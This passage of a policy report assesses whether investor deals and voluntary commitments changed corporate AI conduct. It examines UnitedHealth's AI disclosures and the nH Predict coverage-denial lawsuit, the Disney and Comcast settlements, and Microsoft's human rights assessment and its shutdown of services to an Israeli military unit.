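Investors can threaten to file again, but voluntary industry programmes often have no such threat behind them. The best-known example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which the main US trade association launched in 1989 after the Bhopal disaster damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. In its early years, the programme had no outside auditors and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

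*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies before and after its launch, using the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. The paper concluded that such a programme is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without improving.

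Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later confirmed the result using a longer record and a different method of correcting for which companies joined. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The same two researchers found a much better result for safety, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut accidents by more than half. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A voluntary programme can help a company do what is already in its interest. Similarly, an AI developer may be more likely to keep a promise to protect its model from theft than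 one to delay a profitable release.

Programmes with an outside check have done better on pollution too. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's effect on the environment, and an outside auditor must certify that a site meets it. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified sites cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the study accounted for each site's earlier emissions, record of obeying the law and decision to seek certification.

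The auditors check a site's management system rather than whether its emissions are low, so the standard is still fairly weak. Sites also chose whether to seek certification, and correcting for that choice is less convincing than assigning certification at random would be. Even so, the contrast with Responsible Care suggests that an AI deal should name someone outside the company to check that the promise is kept.

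### How publication made mines safer

The clearest evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from the Dodd-Frank Act. Since 2010 this US law has required companies that report to the SEC and own US mines to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The government's mine inspectors had already been posting these records online, so the law only put existing information where investors would see it.

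Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, used this to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the information itself. They compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners didn't, before and after the law. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% more at the covered mines than at the others, and injuries by 13% more. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the covered mines gave up some output by working more slowly or putting more effort into safety.

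The researchers point to the stock market as one likely cause. Few investors would have searched the inspectors' website, but many read financial reports and could sell their shares in a company with a bad record. Managers who expected this had a reason to fix problems before the next report.

The study implies that a document can fail the novelty check and still change conduct if it puts old facts in front of people who can act on them. An AI company's promise to move a figure from an obscure web page into its annual report could therefore be worth having, if the figure is accurate and describes something harmful.

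Other readers can have a similar effect. The US workplace safety regulator named employers in press releases only when their fines exceeded a certain size. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what happened after fines just above and just below that cut-off. After a press release, other workplaces nearby became much more careful, and he estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. His evidence suggests that employers worried about how their own workers would respond.

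Both results depend on a government that inspects workplaces and can punish violations. Neither study shows that a company's own account of its conduct would have worked as well.

Even well-known findings about disclosure can be wrong. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) credited hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, and for years this was a standard example of successful disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) added more data and found that the effect disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, and illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

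### Which conditions could hold for AI companies

An investor who settles for a general report from an AI company will probably receive it, perhaps late, and learn a little from it. The studies give little reason to expect the company to act differently as a result. Where conduct did change, the conditions were more demanding, and AI companies meet some of those conditions better than others.

*Someone other than the company measured the conduct.* Inspectors counted the violations at the mines. This condition could hold for some AI users, especially insurers, because state regulators can audit their decisions and patients can appeal them. It is harder for a film company to meet because no public body records which jobs or scenes involved AI. Outsiders can test a developer's model once it is on sale, but they can't see whether the company skipped a test before release or overruled its safety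 staff. A deal would have to give an outside evaluator access to that information.

Measurement isn't enough by itself. The government published the emissions of Responsible Care members throughout the period King and Lenox studied, but the members didn't improve faster than their competitors.

*The readers could punish bad conduct.* Investors could sell a mining company's shares, and workers could complain or leave. Employers that buy health insurance could act on an insurer's figures, and film unions could use a studio's disclosures in contract negotiations. For AI developers, the most powerful readers may be large business customers and the skilled staff that competitors want to hire. Shareholders have less power at a developer that insiders control, and campaigners can't file shareholder proposals at a privately held one.

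*The pressure continued after the company complied.* Mine owners had to report again every year, and companies that ignored the letter about climate targets risked exclusion from an index. Investors can keep up similar pressure by filing further proposals. New York State's pension fund filed one at the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs in 2020, and the company agreed to cut its emissions by 25% by 2025, a goal it met early. The fund filed again in late 2023, and the company set new goals, including "near net-zero" emissions by 2050. This is one favourable case that Ceres chose to highlight, and the company might have made the 25% cut anyway. Investors in listed AI companies can do the same for as long as they can file proposals.

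*The demand was for a result.* In the climate letters, investors asked for a target, and the withdrawn proposals on pay concerned amounts that anyone could look up the following year. A company that uses AI can promise a maximum share of automated refusals that patients overturn on appeal. A developer can promise not to release a model until an outside evaluator has completed a specified test. Both promises would constrain a company more than publishing a report, so it is more likely to refuse them, and the investor may then have to let the proposal go to a vote.

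## Did the promised reports appear, and were they new? UnitedHealth, Disney and Comcast

UnitedHealth, Disney and Comcast, all mainly users of AI, settled in early 2024 over nearly identical requests for a public report on how the company uses AI, how its board oversees that use, and any ethical guidelines it has.

The investors gave their reasons in a supporting statement below the request. In its statement, which PRI's *AI Transparency Report at Comcast Corp* reproduces, the AFL-CIO objected to companies training AI on copyrighted works or performers' voices without consent and payment. The Decoder's *Apple and Disney not allowed to sneak AI decisions past shareholders* quotes the same objection from the filings at Apple and Disney. SHARE cited reports that naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth had bought, used algorithms to predict when patients could leave a nursing home, and that these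 algorithms were delaying or denying care.

The request itself included none of these concerns. Disney could have met it in full without mentioning actors, and UnitedHealth without mentioning naviHealth.

UnitedHealth made the most specific promise of the three, naming six items and setting a deadline in the next quarter. It went beyond the proposal by including complaints and limits, which SHARE hadn't formally asked about. But it left out the proposal's first item, an explanation of what the company uses AI for.

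Much less is public about the other two promises. Cavé and colleagues, citing the trade publication Responsible Investor, report only that Disney and Comcast agreed to enhance their disclosures on their use of AI. They mention no deadline or required contents. Almost any new paragraph about AI would satisfy such a promise, so an outsider could hardly show that either company had broken it.

### What UnitedHealth published

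UnitedHealth Group (2024) released its 2023 sustainability report on 16 May 2024. Cavé and colleagues found that it included a section on the responsible use of AI. The report came out within the promised quarter, 18 days before the annual meeting scheduled for 3 June. SHARE could still have raised questions at the meeting, but it no longer had a proposal on the ballot.

SHARE had announced "a report", and UnitedHealth published a section of an annual report. The company's press announcement covered its work on housing, scholarships and carbon emissions but did not mention AI. Its *Reporting and data* page offered the sustainability report, its individual chapters and several data files, but no separate report on AI. The section is therefore the most likely candidate for the promised disclosure, although Cavé and colleagues don't say that UnitedHealth presented it that way. As SHARE described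 it, the promise set no length or format, so a section could reasonably count.

The harder question is whether the section was new. UnitedHealth had already published on the subject twice, which SHARE's proposal did not mention.

UnitedHealth Group first reported on its AI in its *2021 Sustainability Report*, released in June 2022, which gave the subject two pages. The company listed six principles (mission, trust, fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy) and described a group of senior staff who oversaw AI. It planned a Machine Learning Review Board to check models for bias, and was working on a process for suspending or delaying a model until someone had dealt with the risk.

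The next year's report, *Our Mission in Action*, came out in June 2023 and cut the subject to one page. It dropped the six principles but added some new information. It said the review board had examined all the models with the highest potential for harm in 2022, had set up a process for AI bought from other companies, and would finish reviewing every model in the organisation in 2023.

The table compares these two reports with the 2023 report, as described by Cavé and colleagues and by UnitedHealth Group's web summary, *Responsible business practices*.

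| Item | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI (in the request only) | Broad purposes, such as spotting disease early and speeding up administration | Covered, with no details in either description |
| Board's role (in the request only) | No mention of the board of directors | Oversight extends "from the board of directors down" |
| Ethical guidelines | Six principles in the 2021 report, none listed in the 2022 report | Principles and guidelines |
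| Governance structures | Senior clinical, technology, privacy and legal staff | Almost the same sentence, with internal and external advisers added |
| Guardrails | Bias checks and a guide for staff who build models | No details |
| Limits | A planned process for suspending or delaying models | Not mentioned |
| Complaints | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Review mechanisms | An internal board, plus comments from outside advisers | An independent assessment of the AI programme |

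Both descriptions of the 2023 report are short, so the full section could include items they omit. But it would be odd for both to leave out a complaints procedure if the company had announced one. Of the promised items, limits and complaints mattered most to a patient whose insurer had stopped paying for a nursing home.

The most clearly new items are the board's role, which takes up one sentence in the summary, and the independent assessment. The assessment could be valuable, depending on who carried it out and whether the company published the results, but neither description covers either point. Much of the rest was old. The web summary repeats the previous year's main sentence on governance with "leaders" changed to "experts".

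UnitedHealth had published a set of principles two years before the 2023 report and then dropped them from its report. A reader who compared the 2023 report only with the one before it would miss this and probably count the principles as a gain from the deal. A fund that reads several years of a company's reports before deciding what to propose is less likely to use its leverage to get back something the company has already published.

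The new material also didn't stay prominent for long. The web address that once held the AI summary now leads to a general page, *Sustainability at UHG*, which mentions responsible AI in a single clause. The company's summary of its next annual report, *Inside the UnitedHealth Group 2024 Sustainability Report*, covers home visits, rides to appointments and paper savings but not AI, though the full report may still discuss it. SHARE's announcement mentions only one report, so UnitedHealth apparently had no duty to report on AI again.

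UnitedHealth therefore partly passes the delivery check, because it published something on time but two of the promised items do not appear in any available description. It only narrowly passes the novelty check.

### No identified report from Disney or Comcast

It is not confirmed that either Disney or Comcast published a promised report. Cavé and colleagues, writing after most of the 2024 annual meetings, pointed to UnitedHealth's new section but named no document from the other two. PRI lists the Comcast proposal as withdrawn without giving a reason, while its UnitedHealth entry describes what the company promised.

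A web search for a resulting Disney report returned only news stories about the SEC decision that came before the deal, such as TheWrap's *Disney Shareholders to Vote on Demand for AI Transparency*. One search is weak evidence that no report exists, because Disney may have put a few paragraphs on AI in its annual social responsibility report or next proxy statement, where a general search could easily miss them. The same applies to Comcast, whose own publications are the next place to look.

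Checking is hard partly because of how the investors settled. SHARE published its terms, and if the AFL-CIO got equally specific terms from Disney and Comcast, it could easily have published them too.

A general statement would also not address the AFL-CIO's main concern. In its own statement, the AFL-CIO asked for consent and payment when companies train AI on a performer's voice or likeness. A media company can publish ethical guidelines that endorse "respect for creators" without revealing whether it has licensed any voices.

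### How UnitedHealth decides when care should end

A test of whether conduct changed is easiest to define for UnitedHealth, because SHARE named the practice that worried it. The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people. These plans often require approval before they pay for post-acute care, which is care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after a hospital stay.

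NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days that care should last. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that it compares a new patient with a database of about six million others. NaviHealth built the tool and also served Humana, a rival insurer, so in this respect UnitedHealth is an AI developer too.

The news organisation STAT reported on the algorithm in March 2023. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, naviHealth's internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, which would leave an employee almost no room to disagree with the software.

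In November 2023, families of UnitedHealth members sued the company, alleging that it used AI to deny coverage. Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the case could cover thousands of people in 21 states. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

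The best-known claim from the lawsuit is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter traces it to the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. Still, such a high reversal rate among appeals is a bad sign.

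In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, based on more than 280,000 pages of documents. Blumenthal (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, summarised it in a letter to UnitedHealth's insurance business. The staff found that UnitedHealth and others refused a growing share of requests for some kinds of post-acute care while investing heavily in predictive technology. They also described ways employees may have been under pressure to follow the software.

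The staff made an official finding about refusals and a more tentative one about their cause. Neither can show whether the deal changed anything, because the staff's data ended in 2022, more than a year before SHARE withdrew its proposal.

UnitedHealth consistently told the subcommittee that AI did not make final decisions about patients' care. In an investor document from late 2024, UnitedHealth Group wrote that it wanted AI to support but "not replace" critical human decisions. In the lawsuit, it tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025).

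These answers all concern who signs the refusal, but SHARE was worried about performance targets. Even if UnitedHealth is telling the truth about its doctors, the 1% target could still have determined the outcome of most cases. A useful report would have described how the company evaluates the people who review AI recommendations.

There is little sign that the 2024 section did so. In October 2025, 17 months after it appeared, Blumenthal asked UnitedHealth to name its predictive tools, explain how it used them and list "any limitations on its use". Limits were among the things UnitedHealth had promised SHARE. He also asked what the company had done since October 2024 to stop the tools from unduly influencing clinicians. Blumenthal complained that regulators and the public still lacked critical information, which suggests he was not just asking for things the company had already published,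 as politicians sometimes do.

Potter cites 2023 figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers, which refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for advance approval, or about 6%. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. These figures cover every kind of care, so they don't show how nH Predict performed, and they too predate the deal. The American Hospital Association, whose members lose money when insurers refuse to pay, said in 2024 that refusals had risen significantly since 2022 and named AI as one reason.

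In December 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare proposed safeguards on insurers' use of AI and a requirement that they report more data, which could have produced better figures. The Trump administration left both out of the final rule in April 2025. If a deal had required UnitedHealth to publish its own refusal and reversal rates for post-acute care, it would now be providing some of the missing data.

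In December 2025 UnitedHealth Group published *Our Commitment to Strong Performance and Progress* (2025), which summarises two consultancies' reviews of how it manages care. The consultancies judged its policies "robust, rigorous and generally sound" and suggested improvements. In response, UnitedHealth drew up 23 action plans, due for completion by the end of March 2026. The summary doesn't mention AI or nH Predict. A new chief executive had ordered the reviews in June 2025, so it is hard to credit SHARE's deal for them. One of the two reviewers was FTI Consulting, which employs Cavé and colleagues.

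No public evidence shows that UnitedHealth changed how it used the algorithm after the deal. It may have done so privately, but for now this report has no before-and-after figures to check.

### A lawsuit that reaches further than the report

The patients' lawsuit has moved slowly, but it has forced out more information than the shareholder proposal did. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that the claims depend on plan documents in which UnitedHealth told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

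In September 2025 the court rejected UnitedHealth's attempt to narrow the first stage of evidence-gathering. In March 2026 the court ordered it to hand over internal records showing whether the company had designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case* (Albarazi, 2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes the set of documents as expansive in its summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

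Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, connect the broad order to the nature of the claims, which concerned whether the insurer had kept its contractual promises. Patients probably can't sue over a sentence about human review in a sustainability report, but they may be able to if the same sentence is in their plan documents. An investor who can't get a better report could therefore ask the company to move its existing promise into the contract.

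The order has its own weakness as disclosure because the documents go to the patients' lawyers and may never become public. The court also has not decided whether the allegations are true, and the two sides had not agreed on any facts by September 2025, according to their *Joint Status Report* (2025). In May 2026 the court reset the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected members, with the patients' expert evidence due in September. In August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

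### Did the companies that refused publish less?

Apple, Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery and Paramount received the same request but didn't settle, and shareholders at all four voted it down. If the three deals led to more disclosure, the companies that settled should have published more than these four.

Apple is the clearest case, and it doesn't help the argument for settling. It gave a rough public deadline after refusing to settle, while no deadline is public for Disney or Comcast, which did settle. Apple's shareholders rejected the proposal on 28 February 2024. At the same meeting, chief executive Tim Cook promised to disclose more about the company's plans for generative AI later that year, according to Rathbones' *Apple*, an account by an investor that voted for the proposal.

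SHARE attributed Cook's promise to the vote. The timing makes that plausible but uncertain. Cook spoke at the meeting, so he must have decided what to say before the final count. But most shareholders vote in advance, and companies can usually see a large protest coming.

Cook also promised to disclose Apple's plans for generative AI, which was different from what the AFL-CIO had requested. Apple could keep that promise by launching a product, and it did so in June 2024 with Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features. It published a short list of responsible AI principles alongside the launch, which partly answered the request for ethical guidelines. But Apple had strong commercial reasons to talk about AI that summer, and it would have launched the product whatever its shareholders wanted.

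For the other three companies, Cavé and colleagues record the votes and the boards' arguments, mainly that existing policies were enough and that a report could reveal strategy. They don't follow what the companies published afterwards, so the comparison that would best test the Disney and Comcast deals has yet to be made.

Comparing the five media companies would be a fairly good test, because they are in similar businesses and the 2023 strikes by writers and performers, partly over AI, affected the whole industry just before the proposals arrived. Someone could collect what each company had published about AI by the end of 2023 and by the end of 2025. If Disney and Comcast added much more than the others, the deals probably mattered. If Netflix, where support for the proposal was highest, added as much as they did and Paramount added little, the threat of a vote would look more important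 than the deals. If all five published much the same, the strikes or the general growth of AI would be a better explanation.

These companies are poor comparisons for UnitedHealth because none of them decides when to stop paying for someone's care. UnitedHealth's own history is more useful. It had covered AI in its last two annual sustainability reports, both published in June, so a third section in mid-2024 was likely with or without SHARE. But the coverage had shrunk from two pages to one. The deal may have had a small effect by reversing that decline and prompting the new sentence about the board, which matches a specific request from SHARE.

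Humana would be a better comparison for judging whether UnitedHealth's conduct changed. It used naviHealth's services, faces a similar lawsuit and doesn't appear among the companies that Cavé and colleagues counted as receiving AI proposals. If UnitedHealth's refusals of post-acute care had fallen after May 2024 while Humana's had not, the deal would be one possible reason.

Even if UnitedHealth's conduct changed, there would be another possible cause besides the investors' deal. On 6 February 2024, weeks before SHARE announced that deal, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to assist with a coverage decision but could not base the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. That warning was backed by federal law and applied to Humana as well as UnitedHealth. If both companies changed, the agency would more likely be the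 cause than the investors.

### Whether the investors came back

SHARE had called the disclosures first steps, but neither its announcement nor PRI's record of the proposal includes a later assessment of what UnitedHealth published. Quartr's summaries of the company's proxy filings show no follow-up AI proposal. They list one shareholder proposal for 2025, on payments to departing executives, and one for 2026, on an independent chair. SHARE may have continued the conversation in private, which these documents would not show.

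Other investors did return to UnitedHealth, but with different demands. In December 2025 a coalition of faith-based investors filed the proposal on the effects of the company's acquisitions, and a judge later let UnitedHealth exclude it. The coalition's announcement, ICCR's *Shareholders Rally in Defense of Patients* (2025), describes the proposal as a response to public alarm about corporate consolidation in healthcare.

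The supporting statement for the independent-chair proposal comes closer to SHARE's original concern. In PRI's *Separate Chair & CEO at UnitedHealth Group Incorporated*, the proposer cites the American Medical Association as reporting little improvement in the approval process, despite promises to ease it. The association represents doctors, who do much of the work of seeking approval. The passage doesn't mention AI, but it concerns the same decisions, and the proposer used it to argue for changing who runs the board instead of asking for another report.

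## Did conduct follow? Microsoft's human rights assessment, 2021 to 2026

Microsoft develops AI and rents out computing power through its Azure cloud. One Catholic congregation has spent five years asking whether the company follows its own human rights policy when it sells to governments, whereas the faith-based investors at UnitedHealth came back with different demands.

In June 2021, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary filed a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to commission an independent report on human rights. According to Open MIC's *Facing Investor Pressure, Microsoft Agrees to Publish Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment*, the investors were worried about Microsoft's contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a surveillance system it had developed for the New York police, and its work for the Department of Defense.

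In October 2021 Microsoft agreed to an assessment of its law enforcement, immigration and other government contracts. The law firm Foley Hoag would plan the structure with Microsoft but keep "editorial control" over the contents, and would consult the communities most affected. The report was due online in late 2022. The congregation withdrew its proposal. Michael Connor, director of the advocacy group Open MIC, said in its *Microsoft Agrees to Human Rights Review in Deals With Law Enforcement, Government* that investors were "putting our faith in Microsoft and Foley Hoag to be conscientious".

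### How the scope shrank

Foley Hoag had editorial control over its report, but Microsoft had a large say in what it studied. Open MIC said in its announcement that shareholders expected a review of Microsoft's 16 or more active contracts with ICE and the US border agency. On 20 October, a week after Fortune published *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (2021), Microsoft announced that the review would not cover all its specific contracts. Foley Hoag reviewed none of them, explaining that they contained confidential material and that there were too many, with terms too varied, to assess properly. Unless Microsoft had warned the investors privately, they learned of this limit after they had given up their vote.

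The assessment also excluded military customers. The proposal had named several defence contracts, but Microsoft's executives told Foley Hoag that including them could make the assessment too broad. Foley Hoag discussed the omission with about 20 representatives of groups involved in developing the proposal, and many were disappointed. Some warned that foreign governments might use Microsoft's military products to commit atrocities.

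Including the US military in the assessment would probably not have uncovered the problem involving Israel that emerged in 2025, because the assessment covered only harm to people in the United States. But including it might have led Microsoft to build better checks for military customers in general.

### What the assessment found

Foley Hoag finished about six months late. Its report, *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023), is 52 pages long and draws on internal documents, a three-day visit to Microsoft's headquarters and interviews with more than 50 people, including 11 senior executives. The outside interviewees were mainly former government officials and people from advocacy groups, universities and investment firms. Microsoft had promised to consult affected communities, but Foley Hoag appears to have heard from them largely through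 organisations that represent them.

The assessment applies the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Microsoft says it follows. Under these principles, a company can cause harm, contribute to harm by someone else, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that causes or contributes to harm should help put it right, while one that is only linked to harm should use its influence to reduce it.

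Foley Hoag found no case in which Microsoft caused harm. Usually the company supplied a general platform on which others built their own software. In a few cases its consultants had helped develop the product, as with the New York police system, which combines cameras, licence-plate readers and other sensors. Foley Hoag judged that Microsoft would have a direct link to any abuses the system enabled. It decided Microsoft did not contribute to them, but called the question "a close one".

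Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* objects that Foley Hoag ignored the UN human rights office's guidance for technology companies. One question in that guidance is whether a company knew or should have known about a risk and failed to act. Open MIC also rejects Foley Hoag's comparison of a cloud platform to paper that someone might use to write a book.

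The objection is strong for the New York system, where Microsoft knew both the customer and the purpose. It is weaker for ordinary cloud storage, since a supplier may not know what a customer keeps there. But the supplier usually knows who the customer is, and some customers pose obvious risks.

In the assessment's most useful disclosure, Foley Hoag found that Microsoft's teams usually looked for human rights risks without a formal process, and that staff had few internal procedures to guide them. Outsiders would probably not have learned this from Microsoft's published policies, so the assessment passes the novelty check. It only partly passes the delivery check, because it was late and left out contracts that the investors had expected it to cover.

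### Twenty-three recommendations and no public reply

Foley Hoag made 23 recommendations, 20 of which are worded as things Microsoft or one of its teams "should consider" doing. A company can satisfy that wording by considering a step and rejecting it. Only one recommendation opens with a plain instruction, which is to encourage government customers and other partners to uphold Microsoft's human rights commitments.

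The softer recommendations include training agencies before selling them products for high-risk work, opening a channel for outside groups to report harm, and assessing Microsoft's relationships with military agencies. The last would have covered a subject that Microsoft had asked to leave out of the human rights assessment.

Although Open MIC criticised the analysis, it supported the recommendations and asked Microsoft to publish a timeline and report its progress. Two years later, the campaign group Ekō and three allied organisations wrote in *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* (2025) that the company had not publicly committed to carrying out all the recommendations. They also found no public confirmation that it had assessed its military contracts.

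Microsoft says it tracks how it responds to all its human rights assessments, so it may have acted on some of Foley Hoag's advice without disclosing it. Outsiders can't tell how many recommendations it accepted. The 2021 deal secured a report but apparently did not require Microsoft to respond to it.

Some investors also voted for a report on military use. PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology* records 20.43% support for an independent report on government customers' use of the company's technology, including under defence contracts. The record doesn't date the vote, and it describes a Pentagon cloud contract as a future prospect, although the Pentagon cancelled that contract in July 2021. The vote is therefore poor evidence of how shareholders reacted to Foley Hoag's work.

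### From "no evidence" to a shutdown

In early 2025 the Guardian and the Associated Press reported that Israel's military had relied on Microsoft's technology during the war in Gaza. In May, Microsoft acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025).

Microsoft (2025) said in the same statement that it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it didn't name. It said that, after interviews with dozens of employees and a check of documents, it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service.

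The second conclusion lasted less than three months. On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. They said the archive held roughly 200 million hours of recordings and that the military had used it to choose targets. Their evidence included internal Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

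On 15 August, Microsoft announced a new review led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) reported that the review had found preliminary evidence supporting the press reports.

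Microsoft cut off part of a military customer's service 50 days after the Guardian's story, so it passes the conduct check for that customer. The change was narrow, because Microsoft still sells software and cloud services to the ministry. It may also have done little for the people under surveillance, because Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

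### Why Microsoft's own checks missed it

In May 2025 Microsoft said it couldn't see software running on customers' own servers, or the ministry's operations on other companies' clouds. These are real technical limits, but they can't explain this failure, because the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own cloud.

In September, Smith gave privacy as the explanation, crediting the Guardian with revealing information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Cloud customers, including hospitals and newspapers, have good reason to want that protection. Microsoft could itself do serious harm if it searched their files whenever it suspected something.

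Like the first review, the second did not examine the ministry's files. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, investigators relied on the company's own business data. They found evidence in the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft presumably held much of this information in May, when it reported no breach.

Microsoft lacked a reason to check its storage records, which show how much data a customer keeps but not whether it consists of phone calls. In August, Microsoft said the Guardian had supplied "additional and precise allegations". So the privacy rule explains part of the failure, and the rest seems to come from how Microsoft searched its own records and listened to its staff. Ekō and its partners cite the Guardian's claim that some Microsoft engineers knew the data included raw intelligence. Investor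 Advocates for Social Justice, the group that represents the congregation, says employees had raised such risks since 2024. Foley Hoag warned in 2023 that staff lacked standard procedures for passing such concerns upwards.

A defender of Microsoft can fairly argue that its published rules mattered in what happened next. Its terms of service banned mass surveillance of civilians, which gave journalists, employees and investors a specific rule to cite. Microsoft then applied the rule to a military customer, though this did the company some harm. A company without such a rule could have called the matter its customer's business.

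The published rule therefore shaped Microsoft's response once the facts were public, but it had done little to reveal them. Neither the rule nor the discovery came from the 2021 deal. Smith said Microsoft had applied its principle on surveillance for more than two decades, and the 2021 proposal was about a human rights statement that already existed. The shutdown fails the cause check because the journalists' investigation explains it much better than a four-year-old agreement about US agencies.

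### Old advice in the new measures

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026, along with five steps to improve its oversight. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, describe them as tighter controls on work with national security agencies. Several resemble Foley Hoag's recommendations from three years earlier:

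| Foley Hoag's advice in 2023 | Microsoft's step in 2025 or 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Add human rights options to the online form that employees use to report concerns | A new section of the same portal, called Trusted Technology Review | Figures on reports received and action taken |
| Assess relationships with military agencies | Stronger checks before signing national security contracts | An announced assessment of all existing military contracts |
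| Look again at earlier checks on the riskiest uses of AI | Periodic reviews of policies as circumstances change | A timetable |
| Consider a dedicated channel for outside groups to report harm | None among the five steps | The channel |

Microsoft credits the changes to Covington's suggestions and its own ideas, and its summary doesn't mention Foley Hoag's assessment. The simplest explanation is that the scandal prompted the changes. Foley Hoag's earlier assessment may have made them easier to design, but that would be a small effect.

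The coming shareholder vote may have affected when Microsoft told investors about the first step. The company described the new reporting section in its *Additional Proxy Materials* (2025), filed on 5 November, a month before the annual meeting. Employees can use the section anonymously, but it is unclear whether they will. Microsoft had fired four workers that year who took part in protests over Gaza, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice argues that the firings may deter people from reporting harm.

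Another of the five steps concerns employees with security clearances from foreign governments. These employees may know what a military customer is doing but not be free to tell head office, so this step could matter more than another training course. Microsoft has promised changes here but hasn't said what they will be.

The New Arab's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch over Israeli army's use of Azure* (2026), citing the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported in May that the head of Microsoft's Israeli operations and other senior figures had lost their jobs after an investigation. These departures may be the most drastic consequence, but The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points out that Microsoft's June summary doesn't mention them. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that the public should not have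 to infer the connection.

The summary also disappointed investors who had expected more detail. In August 2025 Microsoft had promised to publish the review's factual findings, but most of the five-page summary covers the company's general policies and future plans, and only a couple of sentences describe the evidence. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says the summary doesn't explain the method, which is slightly unfair because Microsoft does disclose that investigators used only business data. But Microsoft doesn't disclose whether anyone used the recordings to choose targets, and it has not withdrawn its May 2025 statement that it found no evidence of such harm.

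Microsoft disclosed more in 2023 than in 2026, which is some evidence that the original deal improved disclosure. Under that deal, a named law firm with control over its text published a full report, including criticism of Microsoft's procedures. In 2026 Microsoft had no such agreement and wrote its own summary of Covington's work. The deal is probably not the only reason for the difference, because Covington was investigating possible misconduct by a particular customer, and those findings are harder to publish than a general assessment.

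### The investors come back

The congregation had submitted a new shareholder proposal in July 2025, before the Guardian's story about the phone calls. The proposal asked Microsoft to report on how well its human rights due diligence, the process for finding and preventing harm, detects misuse of its AI and cloud products.

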